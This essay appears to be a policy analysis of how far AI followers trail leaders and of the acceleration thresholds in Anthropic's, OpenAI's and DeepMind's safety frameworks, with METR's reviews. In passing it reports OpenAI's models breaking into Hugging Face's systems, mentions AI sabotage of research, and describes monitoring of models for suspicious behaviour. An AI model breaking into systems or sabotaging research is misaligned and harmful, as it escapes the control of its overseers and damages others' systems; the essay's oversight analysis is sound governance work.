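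Training on a rival's answers probably does the most to help developers catch up. Training a smaller model on about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of R1's output is enough to give it much of R1's ability, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. But Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that training on rivals' answers makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

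Narayanan and Kapoor say AI spreads because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build it and can't all keep secrets. But followers also depend on access to the leader's products, which the leader can cut off by keeping its best models to itself. It would have the strongest reason to do so when its lead was most valuable.

### How far behind the followers are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Raschka, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and grew by a day each day because no better open model came out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

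The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

These figures depend on which test is used. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 in October on a different index from the one Raschka used, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found an average gap of only four months for open-weight models between January and May, or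 six by a stricter test.

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The leading companies also don't release all their best models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, or an earlier version of it, six weeks before the company announced it. The gap between a follower and the best model in any laboratory is therefore larger than the public figures, by an amount outsiders can't measure.

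Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 estimate that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind has held up well and was, if anything, cautious. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that American policymakers had found similar estimates comforting until Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

A lead of a few months can persist for years. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had been American, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. China soon matches each new American ability, but by then American companies have moved on to the next. Whether that counts as a "lasting lead" depends on whether a country can do anything important with an ability in the few months when it alone has it.

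American companies have much smaller leads over one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. The first company to build AGI would probably have a domestic rival close behind, even if other countries took longer to catch up.

### Inventing a technology and using it

Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim that using AI matters more than inventing it on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compared past industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, one useful in many industries, through its whole economy, rather than by dominating the most important new industries, as the usual account holds. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals,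 but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts, which it did partly by training large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States benefited more from computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that China lags well behind the United States in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. They consider this gap the true source of the American advantage in AI, and don't expect China to close it quickly.

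Ding's cases are good evidence about economic leadership over decades. They are weaker evidence about a technology that improves itself, because machine tools helped to make better machine tools but people still had to design them. They also provide little evidence about war. Germany's lead in chemistry didn't make it the leading economy, but it let the country make explosives in the First World War without the Chilean nitrates that the British navy had cut off. Germany needed only a few large factories to do this and didn't need chemists in every industry.

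For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the value of export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Supporters concede that the controls will widen the gap by a few months at most. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and think such a short delay hardly matters if AI's effects take decades to arrive.

However, a country needs chips to use AI as well as to invent it. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If national advantage depends on diffusion, export controls might matter mainly by limiting how much AI Chinese businesses can run. That would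 be a better argument for export controls than the one Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and it doesn't depend on who builds AGI first.

This argument isn't conclusive. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, which would let other organisations run the model on their own computers. And if diffusion does take decades, China has time to build up its own chip industry.

### If the leader's research speeds up

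Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay when leaders and followers seemed to be improving at roughly the same pace. Suppose instead that a leader is three months ahead when its AI doubles the pace of its research, which is roughly what METR estimates has happened at Anthropic. The table shows the position a year later, with progress measured in months at the old pace.

| What the follower does | Gap in progress | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
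|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| Reaches 1.5 times the old pace after three months | 10.5 months | about 5 months |
| Doubles its pace after three months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Doubles its pace immediately | 3 months | 1.5 months |

In the top row, the leader makes 24 months of progress during the year and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from 3 months to 15. In the third row, the follower takes three months to reach the point where the leader sped up, and then speeds up too. By then the leader has made another six months of progress, measured at the old pace. The gap stays at that size, but the follower now needs only three months to cover it.

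Which of these cases occurs depends on whether AI of a given quality speeds up the follower's research as much as it did the leader's. A follower with a tenth of the chips might gain less, because it can run far fewer copies of an equally good model and far fewer experiments to test their ideas. Epoch AI expects that this could widen the gap in ability within a few years, even if the gap in computing power stays the same. But if the leader sells its model, the follower can use it for research without waiting to build its own, as in the bottom row. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have to give up the revenue from selling its model.

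Benchmark comparisons could miss much of a growing gap. scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. Raschka's figures measure the first. In the top row of the table, the first is 7.5 months and the second is 15 months. For Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 put the first at 4.4 to 5.3 months, but projected that the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its release.

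In cybersecurity the wait was shorter. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that an open-weight model had become about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. So far, public models show little sign that followers are still improving at the old pace. This is only weak evidence that they are keeping up, because Anthropic's acceleration showed most clearly in models it hadn't released.

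A company that stays three months behind the leader falls further behind in ability as research speeds up. If both companies worked ten times faster than before, they would make as much progress in three months as they used to make in two and a half years. The strength of the feedback loop in AI research is therefore relevant to both this premise and the one about self-improvement.

### Whether a lead would bring power

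Fifteen months of progress is a lot, about the gap between OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). But a country that had Sol when its rival had only o3 would gain nothing until someone put Sol to use. The coalition that defeated Iraq had stealth aircraft and guided bombs in service with trained crews, and laboratory designs for those weapons would not have helped it.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with nuclear weapons because the weapons' effects were so immediate, but even nuclear weapons didn't give their first owner lasting dominance. The United States was the only country that had them from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. That lead didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start another war.

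Some uses of AI don't require diffusion through the wider economy, though. An intelligence agency could use a model to break into a rival's networks with a few hundred staff. It might read military plans, or extend a temporary lead by sabotaging the data centres where the rival trains its own models. Militaries are often slow to adopt technology, but software for breaking into computers doesn't need a production line, unlike the F-35 fighter, which took nearly 14 years to get from contract to service.

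A head start can also help defenders. Selected organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar, according to Fasano and colleagues. So a lead of five months was worth having, although it gave nobody a decisive advantage. A country that is months behind can still retaliate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that its researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A government thinking of exploiting its lead would have to expect such attacks in return and, from some rivals, possibly nuclear war.

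Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that a short lead won't bring lasting economic dominance. But they set military AI aside in a footnote, which leaves their premise weakest where a few months are most likely to matter. A lead would bring military dominance only if it lasted long enough for a government to turn a model into working weapons or cyberattacks, and to use them in a way that kept its rival from catching up or striking back. Three months is very little time for that. Fifteen months might be enough for cyberattacks, but probably not for manufactured weapons.

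## When a threshold is useful although nothing changes suddenly

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because AGI brings no discontinuity, reaching it gives nobody a new reason to act. This assumes that people should change what they are doing only when something else changes abruptly. A hospital that needs three years to replace its cryptography is a counterexample, because it has to start long before anyone breaks the old method. A small calculation shows that the assumption fails as a general rule.

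### Acting on a smooth curve

Suppose some use of AI causes expected harm of 1 unit a year at the start, and this figure rises smoothly, doubling every six months. A one-in-ten chance of losing 10 units counts as 1 unit of expected harm, so expected harm can rise before anyone gets hurt. A safeguard would prevent 80% of the harm and cost the equivalent of 10 units a year to run. At first it would prevent only 0.8 units a year. It would break even after about 22 months, when expected harm reaches 12.5 units a year and the safeguard prevents 10 of them.

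If the safeguard takes a year to build, work must start at about month 10. Expected harm is then only about 3 units a year, a quarter of the level that would justify the safeguard's cost. Someone who considered only the current harm would think the project was a waste of money.

Introducing the safeguard a year late also causes a larger net loss than introducing it a year early. A year's delay saves 10 units in running costs but allows about 22 units of harm that the safeguard would have prevented, a net loss of about 12. Introducing it a year early adds 10 units in running costs and prevents about 5 units of harm, a net loss of about 5.

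How early to start building a safeguard depends on how fast the harm grows and how long the safeguard takes to build. In the table, the safeguard and its one-year build time stay the same, and only the growth rate changes.

| Harm doubles every | Safeguard begins to pay | Work must start | Yearly harm at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month 11 | one month before the beginning | 0.8 |
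| 6 months | month 22 | month 10 | 3.1 |
| 1 year | month 44 | month 32 | 6.3 |
| 3 years | month 131 | month 119 | 9.9 |

In the bottom row, a government can wait until the harm is nearly large enough to justify the safeguard. This is roughly the world Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so their relaxed attitude to milestones makes sense there. In the top row, a government that starts at month 0 is already late. None of the curves has a jump, so whether waiting is safe depends on how fast the change is, not on whether it is sudden.

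The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because the best time to act differs between decisions and no single milestone could mark it for everyone. On the original curve, an equally effective safeguard that cost 1 unit a year would become worth its cost at month 2, and one that cost 100 would become worth it at month 42.

### What makes a good trigger

Nobody can observe expected harm directly, so people have to watch something else and decide in advance what they will do when it reaches a certain level. That level can serve as a trigger, a condition that, once met, obliges a company or government to take a stated action. Deciding in advance is useful because people find reasons to excuse themselves when a product launch is close. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes the original idea of AI safety policies as "if-then commitments" of this sort and complains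 that "our civilization seems to lack this technology".

A good trigger should be measurable and track the cause of the harm. It should also leave enough time to respond and be hard for a company with a stake in the result to manipulate.

| Trigger | Tracks the cause | Measurable | Leaves time | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | poorly | no | unknown | no |
| Drop-in remote worker | well for job losses, poorly for other harms | partly | little | fairly |
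| Acceleration factor | well for risks that grow with AI progress | roughly | some | only if outsiders see the data |

AGI is a poor threshold mainly because it has no agreed definition. Companies could also game it, by announcing AGI early to attract investors or by denying it if an announcement brought costly obligations. A better definition wouldn't necessarily help with timing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, about six weeks before anyone at the company welcomed people to the AGI era.

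The drop-in remote worker is a more useful idea for a government worried about jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures something close to it, and the index is fairly difficult to game because people compare each result with work that a client paid for. But scores may rise faster than a government can respond. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months. A government that needed two years to redesign unemployment insurance would have had to start before the index existed to be ready when AI could complete 41.3% of these projects.

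An acceleration factor is a better general warning than any single benchmark, because faster progress makes many kinds of dangerous abilities arrive sooner, including ones nobody has thought to test for. But it doesn't measure how much access people have given AI, and calculating it requires data from several models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power suggests another kind of trigger, based on what people allow AI to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, already includes such a trigger, calling for extra precautions when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to act on their own and to deceive. A company can see from its own records what access it has granted, without deciding how intelligent the system is.

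### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The same policy contains the most informative real example of an acceleration trigger. Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

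For the second case, progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

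The policy uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. In a normal year, computing power for training triples and software becomes three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic admits that its threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company introduced it in 2024, split it in two in 2025, and revised the wording in April and July 2026. Criticism from METR may have contributed to the revisions. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. METR also asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

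The July revision made clear that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of progress but a chip shortage halved it, leaving it unchanged. AI would be contributing a great deal, but nothing would suggest that progress was about to accelerate out of control. This rule is reasonable for a trigger meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement. It would be a poor way to detect AI sabotaging the research it does, which could happen at any pace of progress, but the trigger based on reliance and access covers that danger.

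### What crossing it obliges

Crossing the threshold would not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company's previous policy had a "binary trigger", under which Anthropic would stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw no sense in stopping alone while competitors continued. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post about the change, points out that the company could always revise its commitments, even if many readers had thought them binding.

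The firmest remaining obligation is outside review. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk properly, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion on it.

Anthropic must also delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same score on Epoch AI's index, so this requirement might never have applied. The second situation is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk. It must then delay for as long as it needs to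 match their precautions.

The policy also describes what Anthropic plans to do at this level of capability, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and having AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further, and include controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around and security strong enough to resist very capable attackers. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

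### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covered models in use on 15 July, a week after the revised threshold took effect. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, which METR read. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

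According to Brinsa, METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator gave an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed the public better by describing this as about two. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 turns a ninefold yearly increase into a 76-fold one, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. If the factor had climbed steadily from 1 to 2 over a year, going from 1.97 to 2 would have taken eleven days, and Anthropic publishes a risk report only every three to six months.

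In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are consistent, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

Much of the disagreement is about how sure a company should be before it treats a threshold as crossed. The policy requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling, which suggests that Anthropic must think a doubling is more likely than not. But if acting late does more harm than acting early, it makes sense to act on a smaller chance. Under the worked example's assumptions about those harms, acting would be worthwhile once the chance that the threshold had been crossed exceeded about 28%. Nobody knows how large the harms really are, but a company that waits for 50% is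 implicitly treating both mistakes as equally bad.

The wording leaves room for other disputes too:

- METR compared recent progress with an average over the 19 months to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained period. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025. If its fastest earlier period was 20% above the average, METR's estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.
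- Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% would easily satisfy a requirement of plausibility. But if AI had to double the pace on its own, the same guess would give a factor of only about 1.7.

A single index can also miss the models that matter most. The August report covered Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release. Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the usual range of general skills because it was meant for internal work.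 If so, an index of general ability understated how much Model 2 could speed up research, and a trigger that depended on AGI would have done even worse.

By the autumn, Anthropic's position had shifted. In its filing to sell shares to the public, which Cotra quotes, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes it already has. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic may have been right in both August and the autumn, because its models had improved in between. It also had different incentives in the filing, since investors can sue over risks a company fails to mention, and some of them may find this risk attractive.

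### How well the trigger worked

If Anthropic has crossed its threshold, nothing recognisable happened on the day it did. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that, and a factor of 2.03 is hardly more dangerous than one of 1.97. The threshold was still useful because it gave METR a specific claim to check and the company something to disclose to investors, and it made clear which evidence was missing from the public report. It therefore affected what people did, even though it was chosen partly for convenience and there was no jump in AI's abilities or effects.

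The case is less encouraging for people who hope that companies will bind themselves. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it twice in 2026, decides whether its models have crossed it, and controls most of the evidence. Its explanation of the July change makes sense, but a company could find a sensible explanation for almost any change to a rule it was about to break. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite or ignore thresholds when crossing them seems harmless, but to act as if they had crossed one when a model is obviously dangerous. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about which models to release.

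METR's opinion about the July models also came late, on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. At twice the old pace, a company makes more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. Public documents alone gave an even less complete picture. Mowshowitz lists successive published estimates of the acceleration: at least 1.5 in late September, then about 1.7, then METR's 1.9, which included unreleased models. An indicator in the private August report had already implied 1.97.

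### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI defined acceleration differently in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The "High" threshold was AI that helped each of its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. The "Critical" threshold required either an AI research scientist better than any human or several months in which a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

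OpenAI's Critical threshold therefore had stronger consequences than Anthropic's, but would take effect much later. A company that waited three months to confirm a fivefold acceleration would make as much progress in that time as it previously made in 15 months. OpenAI called this acceleration a lagging indicator and offered the superhuman research scientist as the leading one.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and a higher one for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost. Leaving "substantially" without a number avoids arguments over small differences, such as between 1.97 and 2, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has crossed the threshold. None of the three companies' thresholds required a model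 to be generally intelligent.

### Where the two camps agree

The people who disagree most about AGI agree on much of what a trigger would need. Several of them spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find hardly any. The joint essay in Asterisk by Kapoor and colleagues came out of that workshop.

Neither side commits to a sharp line between AI that is a normal technology and AI that is not, although their statement about "strong AGI" sounds as if they do. The *AI 2027* side adds in a footnote that AI would stop being normal as it approached strong AGI, possibly somewhat before the first such system. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework might remain useful if strong AGI came gradually. Both sides agree that strong AGI within ten years would mean the normal-technology view had failed, which is a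 claim about speed as well as ability.

One prediction the two camps shared already looks doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues expected that automating parts of AI research before strong AGI would speed up total progress, "but not dramatically so", because the remaining parts would limit it. They did not define "dramatically", but Anthropic's policy uses the same word for a doubling, and METR thinks the company's pace has roughly doubled. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical and cryptographic results of 2026. Both camps may therefore have overestimated the time available to prepare.

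Their policy proposals have lasted better. They want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to have enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. They oppose giving present AI autonomous control of critical systems, in which they include nuclear weapons and technology companies. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, even though Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to prevent an intelligence explosion. So both sides want outsiders to have the information that an acceleration trigger depends on. They did not propose a trigger, but said they were working together on indicators that would show which future was arriving.

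### Drastic action and late action

Narayanan and Kapoor object to general triggers on practical grounds. If a government believes that everything changes at one point, it will be tempted to prepare drastic measures, such as a crash programme to reach that point first or a ban on powerful open models. It may also neglect the hospitals and schools where AI is already in use, although most of the benefits and many of the harms depend on how people deploy it. The person close to DOGE who thought that firing experts wouldn't matter because AGI was coming in 2026 made an extreme version of this mistake.

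The objection to using AGI as a trigger is convincing. It would also apply to a rule that forced a company to stop all research when its acceleration factor reached 2. Lorica notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so a company might have to stop because of a choice of statistical method.

Waiting until AI has visibly caused serious harm may leave too little time to respond. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* recommends putting strong technical safeguards in place before companies automate AI research, because the resulting acceleration could make every other risk harder to manage. Some safeguards take years to build. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic doubts that it could feasibly move its work to isolated networks within the next one or two years, and notes that powerful AI may arrive in that period. If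 the company needed such networks by the time its pace of progress doubled, it would have to start building them while there was still little acceleration to measure.

A government or company can meet both concerns by starting with less demanding measures and leaving more demanding ones until the evidence is stronger. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. For example, a company could give auditors monthly figures once its acceleration factor probably exceeded 1.3, and start building slower safeguards at 1.5. METR's estimate of 1.4, which included other developers' models, would have been high enough to require the monthly figures, but its lowest estimate, 1.1, would not. Sending the figures would take little effort if the acceleration proved temporary, and if it continued, the auditors would have a record of it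 before the company had to decide on more demanding measures.
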